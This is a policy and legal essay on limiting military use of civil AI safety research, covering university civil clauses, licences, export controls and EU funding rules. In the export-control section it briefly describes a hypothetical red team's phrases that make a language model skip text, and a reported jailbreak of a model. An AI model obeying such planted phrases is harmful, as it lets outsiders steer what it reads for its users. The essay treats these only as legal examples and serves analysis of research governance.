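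Opponents of the law also appealed to academic freedom, arguing that universities should be able to set their own ethical standards. In March 2026, Bavaria's constitutional court (Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof) ruled on their complaint in *Teilweise erfolgreiche Popularklage gegen Vorschriften zur Kooperation von Schulen und Hochschulen* (2026). It struck down a rule that required universities to work with the armed forces whenever the science ministry found this necessary for national security, because only the federal parliament may pass laws on defence. The education union GEW Bayern welcomed the ruling as a great success in its statement *Verfassungsgericht stoppt Zwang zur Bundeswehr Kooperation an Hochschulen* (2026).

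The judges let the ban on civil clauses stand because they found that part of the complaint inadmissible. They reasoned that the ban gives individual researchers more freedom, since each can still refuse military work. They did not decide whether the ban violates a university's right to govern itself, because no university had joined the complaint.

The judges' reasoning fits a professor better than a doctoral student whose salary depends on a military project. A civil clause protects the student by taking away the professor's choice. The court didn't have to decide which of them has the stronger claim, which is a moral and political question.

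### Licences that exclude military use

A field-of-use licence permits some uses of a work and not others. A patent owner can let a railway company use a method in signalling and refuse a missile maker. A programmer can publish code on the condition that it not be used in weapons.

Code released with a ban on military use no longer counts as open source. The GNU General Public License, one of the most common open-source licences, requires people who distribute a modified program to do so without adding restrictions. If a safety tool contains code under that licence, its developers can't lawfully release it with such a ban. Many companies also reject software with unusual terms, and a hospital would have to work out whether treating wounded soldiers counts as a military use.

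Enforcing a licence is harder still. Meta's terms for its Llama language models prohibited military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at an institute of the People's Liberation Army, had used a Llama model to build a chatbot for military intelligence. Meta said this use was unauthorised, but it could not recall a model that anyone could download. Within days Meta gave American defence agencies and their contractors permission to use Llama, which showed that a developer can also waive its own restrictions.

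The owner of a safety tool may never learn of a licence violation, because armed forces rarely disclose which software a weapon contains. If the US federal government infringes a patent or copyright, directly or through an authorised contractor, the owner can claim compensation but can't get a court order to stop the use. Compensation for a free tool would probably be small.

Copyright protects the code, not the idea behind it, so a contractor can also write its own version. If that took about four person-months, as it did for the verifier Vibecheck, it would cost about 50,000 euros at Confiance.ai's rates, a very small expense for a missile manufacturer.

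### What partners can agree between themselves

A consortium agreement is easier to enforce than a public licence because it binds a few known signatories. The partners normally sign it at the start of the project, when the universities can still withdraw.

The agreement sets the project's scope. The partners might limit the work to airliner cameras and exclude test pictures of military vehicles. This keeps the research civil and protects staff who don't want to work on weapons, but it doesn't limit how the results are used later.

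Rights to results can limit how a contractor uses them. Partners usually keep what they brought to the project, own what they create in it and grant each other access on stated terms. The Bavarian court read the law as protecting the choice of whoever holds the rights to an invention, not as letting the armed forces use other people's results without permission. If the universities own a tool and give the contractor access only for civil products, the contractor needs their permission before putting it in a missile. It is unclear whether a Bavarian university could agree to such a term, since the law prohibits restrictions to civil uses and the court considered only clauses that a university imposes on its researchers.

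Publication terms usually give each partner time to object before a paper appears, for example to protect a trade secret. A university should insist on a short deadline for objections, perhaps 30 days, and on the right to publish failures. If the university lacks that right, a contractor could keep secret a weakness that its civil partners helped find.

The partners can also set up an end-use review, in which the contractor needs a joint panel's approval before it uses the results in a military product. The panel might approve a system that spots birds near an air force runway and refuse a missile seeker. But the contractor often can't describe a secret project to people without security clearance, and academics who obtain clearance accept limits on what they may say. The 2026 life-science policy suggests a weaker substitute, in which a senior manager signs a statement each year, an auditor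 with clearance checks a sample, and the company loses its access if a statement is false.

### A monitoring tool with three owners

Suppose the University of Bremen, a university in Munich and a company that makes both airliner cameras and missile seekers spend three years developing a run-time monitor that raises an alarm when a camera picture is unfamiliar. They publish the code and a paper, and they propose a standard for testing such monitors. Two of the company's engineers also learned that long shadows at sunrise kept setting off the alarm, and spent five months finding a reliable fix, none of which is in the paper.

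Bremen's civil clause requires research to have a peaceful purpose. Making airliners safer meets that requirement, so the project goes ahead, and the company's missile division downloads the code the day it is released. Bremen could read its clause more strictly and refuse to work with any arms manufacturer. The engineers would then never learn about the sunrise problem, but the code and the standard would still be available if the two universities finished the work alone. They might not finish it without the company's flight recordings.

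Suppose the partners add a licence condition against use in weapons. The missile division can't lawfully copy the code, so it reads the paper and writes its own version. The two engineers are free to help because the licence doesn't cover what they know. But a small maker of rescue drones gives up on the tool because its main customer is a navy and its lawyer can't say whether the licence allows sea rescue.

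In a consortium agreement, the company could promise to keep the results out of weapons unless the panel agrees, and to keep the two engineers off missile work for two years. The promise would bind the company even after the code is public, but it wouldn't bind competitors. If five firms make missile seekers, the one that helped pay for the published tool would be the only one not free to use it. The company might therefore refuse to sign, demand a larger share of the rights, or send two junior engineers whom the missile division doesn't need.

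| Instrument | Code | People | Know-how | Standards | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil clause | Open after publication | Closed only if the clause excludes arms companies | As for people | Open | Lost partners, data and money |
| Field-of-use licence | Closed to firms that comply, until they rewrite it | Open | Open | Open | Fewer civil users, legal uncertainty |
| Consortium agreement | Closed to the member, open to its rivals | Closed while the staffing rule lasts | Delayed, because engineers remember | Open | Negotiation, monitoring, reluctant partners |

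Research review, civil clauses and licences do not stop civil research from reaching military use through standards. A standard is useful because everyone in an industry can follow it, and defence agencies already use civil standards. The universities could decline to propose a standard, but airlines would then have no common way to compare monitors.

### The case for no restriction

These examples give advocates of unrestricted research a practical argument. The restrictions delay a determined contractor by a few months, but they also hinder rescue services, hospitals and scrupulous companies, and they bind only the institutions that accept them. The National Academies warned in the Fink report that limits in the United States alone would slow American biomedical research and provide little protection. The warning applies even more to a method that anyone with a computer can reproduce.

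There is also an argument from principle against restrictions. Since 1985 American policy has been that the results of fundamental research should be unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should classify whatever it needs to control. The Fink committee endorsed this rule even for work on pathogens, because it feared that a vague category of "sensitive" research would drive scientists away from defence against disease. If that reasoning holds for anthrax, a method for recognising snow-covered cars probably doesn't need tighter control. The Bavarian government argues that Germany's constitution provides for effective armed forces, which need access to university expertise. On this view, citizens who object to how the army uses a technology should raise this with parliament.

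A researcher can accept all of this and still not want to work for a missile maker. Allowing every use of a published result doesn't oblige anyone to help a particular user. A university could publish its monitor under an ordinary open-source licence, which would let armies as well as hospitals use it, and still decline to partner with the contractor. It would then lose access to the contractor's flight recordings and certification experience. The missile division would get the code and the paper like everyone else, but its engineers would have to solve the sunrise problem themselves.

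## Export controls on safety research

Export control is a government's power to forbid or license the sending of goods, software and knowledge abroad. If a missile maker in another country downloads a university's monitoring tool, export control applies to the project, whatever the partners have agreed among themselves. It also covers advice and training, which a software licence can't cover.

### What EU law controls

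The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) requires exporters to get authorisation before they send listed dual-use items out of the EU. Items include software and technology, where "technology" means the information needed to develop, make or use something. Sending an email can be an export, and so can putting a file where people outside the EU can open it or describing a technology to them over the telephone.

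The list has ten categories, including computers, sensors and lasers, navigation, and aerospace, but none for AI. It covers a safety method mainly if the method is "required" for a listed item, such as certain thermal cameras, meaning that the method is specifically responsible for the performance that put the item on the list. A general procedure for testing neural networks will rarely meet that definition.

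Two exclusions exempt even listed technology from export controls. The first covers information in the public domain, which anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. The second covers basic scientific research, meaning work done mainly to learn fundamental principles and not aimed primarily at a practical goal. Most safety research has a practical goal, so researchers usually have to rely on the first exclusion by publishing their work.

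Some unlisted items also need authorisation under a catch-all rule, which applies when a national authority informs an exporter that an item may be meant for nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, for missiles that can carry them, or for military end use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who knows of such a use must report it. Military end use is narrowly defined here. It includes building the item into military equipment and using "production, test or analytical equipment" to develop or make such equipment. It is unclear whether a program that tests neural networks counts as test equipment.

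Technical assistance includes instruction, training and passing on working knowledge. The regulation requires authorisation for it only if the assistance relates to a listed item and the provider knows, or the authority has told them, that the item is for one of those uses. Member states may extend the rule to unlisted items.

### The two American systems

The United States divides export controls between two departments. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and related technical data and assistance.

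Published information and the results of fundamental research are generally outside the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines fundamental research as work whose results are ordinarily published and shared within the field, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. According to the Bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research meant for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it. Research with a practical aim can also qualify, so a method for making snowploughs safer can be fundamental research in the United States without being basic scientific research in Germany.

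American law also treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's latest country of citizenship or permanent residency. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains this rule on "deemed exports". Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* includes letting a foreign colleague inspect the technology or code, and talking to them about it, among the ways to release it.

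The ITAR also does not control public information, but it controls "defence services" separately. *Defense service*, an entry in the online federal regulations (eCFR) as of June 2026, defines these as helping foreign persons design, test, repair or use weapons, among other activities. Training foreign forces also counts, even if it is informal or by correspondence.

### An open paper on robustness

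An army could use the paper on recognising vehicles hidden by snow or branches to find camouflaged tanks. If a European university had written it for ordinary cameras, the method would not be required for anything on the EU list. Once online, the paper would be in the public domain, and a missile maker in any country would be free to read it.

The answer is less certain if the team developed the method specially for a listed thermal camera. Before publication, the paper would be neither public nor basic research, and posting it online is an export under the EU definition. The team might therefore need authorisation to publish the paper, even though it would no longer be controlled once published.

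In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before publishing experiments that had made bird flu transmissible between ferrets. A court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set the ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, leaving the legal question open. Unlike a snowplough's recogniser, bird flu viruses were on the export control list.

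Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), an American team can publish fundamental research without a licence and send the manuscript to foreign co-authors and reviewers before publication. A contract with a defence partner can complicate this. The team keeps its freedom if the sponsor reviews the paper only to protect patents or confidential information that the sponsor supplied. If the sponsor can block publication for other reasons, the results don't count as fundamental research until that restriction ends. A university that negotiates narrow limits on the sponsor's right to object therefore protects its freedom from licensing as well as its right to publish.

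Material that a partner brings can also complicate matters. If a contractor lends the team controlled recordings from a missile seeker, the recordings stay controlled even though the paper based on them is not. To catch both problems, Berkeley Lab's *Export Compliance Fundamental Research Decision Tree* (2020) has researchers check whether a defence contractor is paying for the work and whether anyone has signed a non-disclosure agreement. A yes to either question sends the researcher to the laboratory's export office, but doesn't necessarily mean that the project needs a licence.

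### Red-team findings shared among partners

Suppose a red team in Toulouse finds 12 phrases that make a language model skip the next paragraph of any document containing them. The team shares the phrases in confidence with its French industrial partner, a laboratory in Boston and an institute in Singapore, so that all three can fix their systems before anyone publishes.

Sending the phrases to Boston and Singapore is an export, unlike sharing them with the French company, but it needs authorisation only if the phrases are listed technology or the catch-all applies. The list entry most likely to apply concerns "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's protections to extract data or make the computer follow outside instructions. The EU and American lists cover technology for developing such software, with exemptions for disclosing vulnerabilities to people who can fix them. A planted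 phrase that takes control of a language model has a similar effect, but it is text, not a program. Governments agreed the definition in 2013, long before such attacks, and whether it covers them is unclear.

Under American law, findings that researchers choose to keep restricted or proprietary become subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if they fall within the regulations' general scope. Whether researchers in Boston then need a licence to send their findings to Singapore depends on how officials classify the findings, where they are going and who will use them. Unlisted technology rarely needs a licence for export to a friendly country. But if the findings are listed, explaining them to a foreign doctoral student in the next office could also be an export.

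The rule allows delays for patents and for a sponsor's confidential information but doesn't mention delays to let a supplier fix a fault, so it is unclear whether findings stay exempt during a short delay for that purpose. If the restriction later ends and the team may publish freely, the findings become exempt again.

The law gives a careful red team an awkward incentive to publish. The EAR generally does not apply if the team posts all 12 phrases online, where criminals can use them, but the team may need legal advice to share them only with people who can fix the problem. Because publication removes the civil-military control and increases the risk of misuse, export law is a poor substitute for the voluntary limits on publication that a research review might recommend.

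If the findings concern a weapon, the ITAR will probably apply instead. If a contractor in DARPA's SABER programme finds a pattern that blinds a military drone, it has produced information about a defence article and would ordinarily need State Department approval to show the pattern to a French partner.

### Hands-on help for a missile maker

The two engineers in the run-time monitor example had learned how to stop sunrise shadows from setting off the alarm, but the published paper does not include this knowledge. Suppose one of them, a European living in Munich, spends a month helping a missile maker adapt the monitor to a missile's seeker.

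If the missile maker is in Italy, the regulation doesn't apply, because the help stays inside the EU. If it is in the United States or Britain, an exemption for close partner countries covers the help. If it is in Brazil, the engineer probably needs no authorisation under the regulation, because Brazil is not under an arms embargo and the monitor is not a listed item. That could change if the missile can carry a nuclear warhead, which is unlikely for an anti-tank missile but possible for a large cruise missile. If the maker is in Russia, sanctions would prohibit the work regardless of the regulation. National laws on military goods may also require a permit, and they differ between member states.

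An American engineer faces a stricter rule. Helping any foreign company test or develop a missile is a defence service, so the engineer needs State Department approval even if the company is in Italy. Some work with close allies is exempt. The approval rule, as reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, applies even if the engineer relies entirely on public information, so the engineer is not exempt just because the monitor is free to download. Brown University's *Defense Services* warns the university's faculty that teaching published research results to a foreign military unit can be a defence service.

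The uncertain cases lie between public teaching and private consulting. A public course on monitors that uses pictures of road signs does not count as help with a weapon, even if missile engineers attend. But a detailed answer to an engineer who asks afterwards about a missile seeker's false alarms might count. In July 2024 the U.S. Department of State (2024) proposed a new definition of "defense service", after a review that looked for services the rules didn't yet cover that give foreigners a critical military or intelligence advantage. The online edition of the regulations still had the old wording in June 2026.

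| Item | EU regulation | American rules | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open robustness paper | Free once published | Free if the team may publish without restriction | Unpublished work for a listed sensor; a sponsor's veto |
| Private red-team findings | Usually free, unless listed or caught by the catch-all | Subject to the EAR, often without needing a licence | Whether an attack phrase is "intrusion software" |
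| Help to a foreign missile maker | Free in many countries, though national law may apply | Needs approval, with some exemptions for allies | When general teaching becomes help with a weapon |

Export law therefore controls know-how more tightly than code or papers, at least in the United States.

### Encryption as a precedent

Governments have tried before to control software that protects people and also has military value. In the early 1990s the United States classified strong encryption programs as munitions. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, an email encryption program, in 1991. When it spread abroad, federal prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case in 1996. MIT Press meanwhile published the program's source code as a book, which anyone could export and scan back into a computer.

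Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled two to one in his favour. The judges held that source code can express scientific ideas and that the export licensing rules gave officials too much discretion, without firm time limits or proper review by a court. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left open whether national security could justify the controls.

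The encryption cases are weaker precedents than campaigners sometimes suggest. No final ruling struck down the controls, and published encryption software must still meet conditions to fall outside the EAR. The government changed its policy partly because foreign companies were selling similar products and online commerce needed encryption.

Much safety research resembles Bernstein's program more closely than AI models do. Specialists read, discuss and improve the source code of a neural-network verifier, whereas a model's weights are billions of numbers, learned in training, that no one reads as an argument. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should have First Amendment safeguards anyway. A court might well protect the publication of a safety tool and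 still allow controls on the model it examines.

### Model weights and the 2025 rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration created the first American export control category for model weights. It covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the weights were published. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each word fragment in the training data, so a model with 500 billion parameters would reach the threshold after about 33 trillion fragments.

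Almost no safety tool would have come near that threshold. The rule would have mattered more to researchers who need the weights of the largest models, such as a foreign team studying how a model works internally.

The AI Diffusion Rule never took full effect. The Trump administration announced its withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, arguing that the rule stifled innovation. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that officials promised a replacement without settling its form.

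### The order against Anthropic

No export control category for model weights was in force, so the Commerce Department used a different power. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

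The dispute began with a piece of safety research. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that, as it understood, the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, which essentially meant asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic found that the technique exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the jailbreak apparently came from Amazon. In Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), an administration official gave another reason for the order, saying that the company's response to the concerns had damaged the government's trust.

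The legal basis was weak. The department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence. The rule the department cited concerns military-intelligence uses by a few countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered all foreigners and didn't name any such use. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan (2026), a former State Department legal adviser, called the controls unprecedented.

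The Harvard Law Review essay also questions whether using a model amounts to exporting it. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the weights or the code, and the bureau earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can ask a model millions of questions and train a copy on the answers. But the deemed-export rule already exempts the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can reverse-engineer it with effort.

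This distinction divides safety researchers by method. Someone who studies a model's internals works directly with the weights, and according to the essay, giving a person the weights is probably a release of technology. A red-teamer who only sends prompts has a much better argument that no export takes place. The June order did not make this distinction. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but while the order was in force, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let the institute repeat those tests.

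The department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and both models were back on 1 July. Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while other models offered comparable abilities. A company could have used another capable model instead of waiting three weeks, unless it wanted Anthropic's approach to safety.

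The order's quick end left the legal question undecided, and the government has since relied on a less formal arrangement. In August it reportedly completed a voluntary framework for advanced models, which Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes as voluntary in name only. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that the text was still secret and that outsiders could not tell whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, foreign safety institutes could lose early access to the models they test. The framework excludes models with published weights, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so foreign researchers can still study them without Washington's permission.

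### Use by one's own armed forces

Export control hardly limits the military use of civil safety research, because an export authority decides which foreign parties may receive a technology, and a country's own armed forces aren't foreign. If Thales moved a method from Confiance.ai into a targeting pod for the French air force, nothing would leave France, so Thales wouldn't need an export licence.

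The EU regulation exempts technical assistance for the armed forces of a member state, and it lets most dual-use items move between member states without authorisation. American law also leaves domestic assistance uncontrolled, because it defines a defence service as help to a foreign person. An American engineer would therefore need approval to help an Italian missile maker but not to help Lockheed Martin.

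European research policy now also distinguishes between foreign and domestic military use. The Council of the European Union's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), the member states' June negotiating position on the next research programme, is not yet law. It defines "research security" as managing three kinds of risk, the first of which is the unwanted transfer of critical knowledge, "for instance if channelled to military or intelligence purposes in third countries". It doesn't mention military use inside the EU as a risk, and elsewhere it supports dual-use research. The definition also covers uses of knowledge that undermine fundamental rights, which could include uses by a member state, but a lawful targeting system for a European army would be hard to bring under that heading.

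Export control does have some effect on weapons that contain civil methods. A manufacturer needs its government's permission to sell a foreign air force a targeting pod that contains a civil safety method. Anyone mainly worried that an abusive regime might get more reliable weapons has a reason to care about that decision, though the government making it may also want the sale.

Governments can also use export controls to put pressure on a laboratory. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms on autonomous weapons less than four months before the June order. The government's stated reasons concerned the jailbreak, and no public document shows that the refusal played a part, although Transformer found it hard to tell whether safety or hostility to the company motivated the decision. In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, argued that export controls can keep AI laboratories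 in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*), which gives any laboratory that believes him another reason to accept its own military's demands.

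## The EU's separation of civil and defence research funding

Export law does not stop a country's own armed forces from using civil safety research, but the European Union has a funding rule that applies inside its borders. Since 2021 it has funded civil and defence research through separate programmes, and work in the civil programme must focus exclusively on civil applications. This looks like the most direct barrier in European law to the transfer of civil research to military use. In December 2025, however, the EU began to open parts of the civil programme to military uses.

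### Two programmes in one framework

The EU's treaties require it to set out all its research in a single framework programme lasting several years. For 2021 to 2027, lawmakers split that framework in two. The larger part, which is what most people mean by "Horizon Europe", was set up under Regulation 2021/695 with about 95 billion euros and supports universities, institutes and companies in every field. The European Defence Fund, set up under Regulation 2021/697 with about eight billion euros, pays only for defence research and development. Each part has its own rules on who may apply.

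The European Commission, which drafts EU laws and runs both programmes, proposed in 2018 that the civil programme focus on civil uses, but not exclusively. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, made the focus exclusive during negotiations. The Commission's *White Paper on options for enhancing support for research and development* (2024) calls the result "an explicit political choice" to treat the two kinds of research as entirely separate fields.

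The lawmakers who separated EU funding for civil and defence research expected knowledge to cross between the two programmes. They mentioned synergies with the defence fund in the civil regulation, and wrote in the defence regulation that they expected benefits to spill over to civilian industry. They placed no matching restriction on the research results.

The defence fund can't support the development of lethal autonomous weapons that strike people without the possibility of meaningful human control over the choice of target and the attack. Software that recommends targets to an officer could still qualify for funding. Early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures are exempt from the ban.

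### What the Commission checks

In reply to a question from Parliament in October 2025, EU research commissioner Ekaterina Zaharieva wrote that research on dual-use technology is not prohibited, but that all activities in a Horizon Europe project must focus exclusively on civil applications (Zaharieva, 2025). The results might still become dual-use technology, possibly after the project has ended.

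The rule therefore concerns what researchers do with the grant. The team that recognises vehicles under snow could use a grant to help snowploughs avoid parked cars, even though an army could use the same method. The team could not spend the grant on pictures of camouflaged tanks. A missile maker could join the project, and the rule would not cover what the company later did with the method.

Applicants assess the ethics of their own proposals, and independent experts evaluate them. The Commission then screens the proposals and can reject one or attach conditions. During a project, the Commission can order an ethics check and, in a serious case, end the project. These powers do little to stop a contractor from passing the software to its missile division after the final report.

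By Zaharieva's account, the rule bars EU funding for military research but not for all dual-use research. A project that sets out to serve both civil and military markets breaks the rule, but a project with a civil aim does not break it merely because its technology has an obvious military use. Many people understand the rule differently. Middle East Eye's *Israel's arms manufacturers benefit from EU funding for cutting edge civilian research* (2026) describes a ban on funding both military and dual-use research, and reports that Israeli arms makers received EU research money despite it.

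Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) have also objected to particular participants. In *Horizon Europe funds allocated to Israeli activities*, Clausen, Kyllönen and colleagues (2025) complained that money had gone to Israel Aerospace Industries, the country's largest aerospace and defence company. Their group, The Left, wanted the Commission to refuse all dual-use research. Christian Ehler, a German conservative who steers the Horizon legislation through Parliament, replied that excluding every technology with possible military uses, and every organisation with ties to an army, would significantly limit civilian research. AURDIP's *EU-Israel scientific collaborations face criticism over potential military use*, published on a campaign group's website, quotes his reply. Excluding organisations with military ties would have removed all the defence contractors from Confiance.ai.

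The Commission found no breach of the civil rule by Israeli participants, so it could not use the rule to exclude particular companies. It did propose to exclude Israeli companies from one part of Horizon Europe, but it based the proposal on Israel's violations of human rights and humanitarian law in Gaza.

The rule was also of little help with a reported case of transfer. In March 2024 the civil liberties group Statewatch found that several Israeli drone companies had received EU research money, and that their technology was potentially in use in Gaza. According to Science|Business' *Academic boycotts over Gaza war jeopardise Israel's place in Horizon Europe* (2024), a Commission spokesperson answered that civil projects may produce technology with a dual-use potential, immediately or after adaptation. Statewatch's finding leaves open whether any EU-funded result reached the battlefield,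 but the Commission's answer implies that such a transfer would not necessarily have broken the rule.

### The first exceptions

By 2024, the Commission wanted more exchange between civil and defence research. In its White Paper that year, it argued that military technology increasingly starts in the civil sector, where private investment is higher and development is faster. It offered three options: improve the existing system, drop the civil-only rule in parts of the next programme, or create a separate fund for dual-use research. In a 2025 resolution, the European Parliament asked the Commission to explore how to make the most of dual-use potential while keeping the next programme civilian.

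On 16 July 2025 the Commission proposed a programme for 2028 to 2034 that would end the exclusive focus on civil applications. It was unclear at first how far the change would go. The Council of the European Union's *EU research and innovation for dual use, security and defence* (2025), a briefing for research ministers, describes it as opening the Accelerator, the European Innovation Council's scheme for young companies. Zaharieva gave a much broader account the day after the proposal. Science|Business' *Horizon Europe will be dual use by default, Zaharieva says* quotes her as calling the division between civil and defence applications "very often artificial" and promising to open the whole programme.

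The EU made the narrower change before 2028. On 16 December 2025 Parliament voted by 519 to 119, with 25 abstentions, for a law that redirects parts of the current budget towards defence, according to the European Parliament's *Incentivising defence-related investments in the EU budget* (2025). Negotiators for Parliament and the Council had already agreed on the text, which the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) reproduces. The Left had tried to have the whole proposal rejected.

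The law makes two exceptions to the civil rule, both within the Accelerator. A company may develop a product with potential military uses as long as it also advances the civilian use. Under a separate scheme for companies ready to grow, the EIC may invest in critical defence technologies, which need dual-use potential only "where appropriate". The law describes this as a targeted exception, requires the Commission to monitor its use and does not decide the rules for the next budget.

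The Commission put the exceptions into practice in June 2026. EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026) reports that small companies developing dual-use technology, including AI, can now apply for grants of up to 2.5 million euros and investments of up to 30 million. A separate call offers 100 million euros for companies in fields such as missile defence and drones, enough for three companies at the maximum of 30 million each. This is the first time an EU programme has bought shares in defence companies.

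Only start-ups, other small businesses and, exceptionally, somewhat larger ones can use the Accelerator. Thales is far too big, and consortia of universities and companies aren't eligible either. Most civil safety research with defence contractors takes place in such consortia, and the 2021 rule still applies to them in full.

The December law also changed Digital Europe, a separate programme that helps organisations use digital technology, so that it now supports dual-use projects under all of its objectives. Under the law, the large computing centres that the EU is supporting, known as AI factories and gigafactories, are also expected to serve the defence industry among others. These changes could matter more for AI safety than a few investments in drone makers, because Digital Europe already helps pay for facilities where companies test AI for hospitals, farms, factories and cities. If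 those facilities accepted defence customers, civil and military systems could undergo the same tests in the same building.

Another proposal, AGILE, would help companies adapt civil technology quickly for military use. In June 2026, members of the European Parliament's committees backed a draft law on defence innovation, apparently this one. *MEPs back new EU defence innovation programme* (European Parliament, 2026) justifies it on the grounds that the war in Ukraine has made fast and cheap innovation critical. A programme like this would pay for turning civil results into military products, which the 2021 design had left to the defence fund, national ministries and companies.

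### The draft for 2028 to 2034

On 24 June 2026, member states' ambassadors confirmed the Council's negotiating position on the next Horizon Europe, which ministers were to adopt without debate. Article 5 commits the programme to "a dual-use by design approach". Some calls for proposals would be exclusively for dual-use technologies, and "open calls" could also support dual-use activities.

The Council of the European Union doesn't define "open call" in Article 5. Elsewhere in the draft, "open" describes funding for which applicants choose their own topic. If it has the same meaning there, a call on a fixed civil topic, such as chatbots in hospitals, might still exclude military work. The Council's "by design" would then be narrower than Zaharieva's "by default", under which every call would accept dual-use projects unless its terms excluded them.

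The draft's list of definitions doesn't include "dual use", although the White Paper had called the lack of an agreed definition an important challenge. When the White Paper appeared, the European Investment Bank counted a project as dual-use only if its promoter expected most of the revenue to come from civil customers. A company that expected to sell test software worth three million euros to carmakers and two million to armies would have met this requirement. The bank dropped it in May 2024. A revenue test would not work for a free toolkit, which has no revenue.

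The Council would keep a separate programme for defence research under a new European Competitiveness Fund, though this provision still depends on the budget negotiations. According to a Council summary, the European Innovation Council (EIC) could also support defence-focused technology, up to a capped share of the civil programme's innovation budget. Purely military research would therefore stay separate, while mixed projects could move to the civil side.

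In Parliament, the industry and research committee adopted its position on 10 November 2026 by 67 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026) reports that the committee wants to raise the budget from 175 to 200 billion euros and protect the independence of the EU's main funding bodies for science and innovation. The article doesn't mention dual use, so the large majority doesn't show how much support there is for military research. In a second vote, 18 members opposed opening negotiations.

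The full Parliament still has to approve the committee's mandate and appears not to have done so by the end of November. The European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026) does not list Horizon Europe among the main votes of the late-November session. Talks can begin only after the member states have also agreed on the funding, so the wording of Article 5 could change considerably before 2028.

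### What each side expects to gain or lose

At a conference in September 2025, Eszter Lakos, a conservative MEP on the research and defence committees, called dual-use research a necessity and argued that whoever wins the technological race will also dominate militarily. Nikos Loutas, NATO's director of innovation, said that breakthroughs once came from military programmes but now come largely from civilian ones, and that Ukraine had shown how quickly and cheaply armies can adapt them. Science|Business's report on the discussion pictured a senior vice president of Thales on the panel with them.

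In 2024, an expert group led by Manuel Heitor, a former Portuguese research minister, argued more broadly that almost all research is dual-use, because technologies such as AI have so many uses and because modern armies need nearly everything, including nutrition research. This is plausible, but it doesn't count against the civil rule as the Commission applies it, because officials only have to decide whether a project's work is civil, not whether the technology is. It is a bigger problem for the new system, because a call reserved for dual-use technologies has to exclude other technologies.

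The sceptics mainly worry about how researchers would work. René Repasi, a Social Democrat MEP, warned that dual-use projects would bring confidentiality rules, extra paperwork and limits on researchers from outside the EU. Science|Business reported that Ehler shared his concerns. Ehler had defended companies with military ties against The Left, but the two positions are compatible, since a company with military customers can still take part in an open civil project. He and Repasi, two of the best-known sceptics, are now responsible for Parliament's two reports on the next programme, which gives them a large part in negotiating it.

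The December law supports part of Repasi's warning. For dual-use work in the Accelerator, it allows the Commission to limit participation to companies from member states, or from member states and selected partner countries. If dedicated calls after 2028 adopted this rule, a British group such as the University of York team that developed the AMLAS safety-case method might be excluded from robustness projects for reasons unrelated to its skill.

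Universities have been less supportive of dual-use research than defence politicians. Science|Business summed up their view in the headline "Universities not in favour of dual-use research". Research organisations don't all agree, however. *Making the most of EU research and innovation investments*, a report on the Swedish engineering academy's website, calls the EU a peace project at its core but argues that rethinking dual use is vital to Europe's ability to defend itself.

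Research ministers broadly favoured dual-use projects, subject to safeguards, when they met on 30 September 2025. Damiani, in *European ministers in favour of implementing dual use projects in Horizon Europe*, reports a demand that agreements between partners clearly separate classified from unclassified parts. Partners can easily separate a toolkit's code from a set of secret infrared pictures. A list of failures that engineers discover by running the code on the pictures is harder to assign to either part, because it could protect a civil operator but also help an enemy hide a vehicle.

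### One toolkit under three sets of rules

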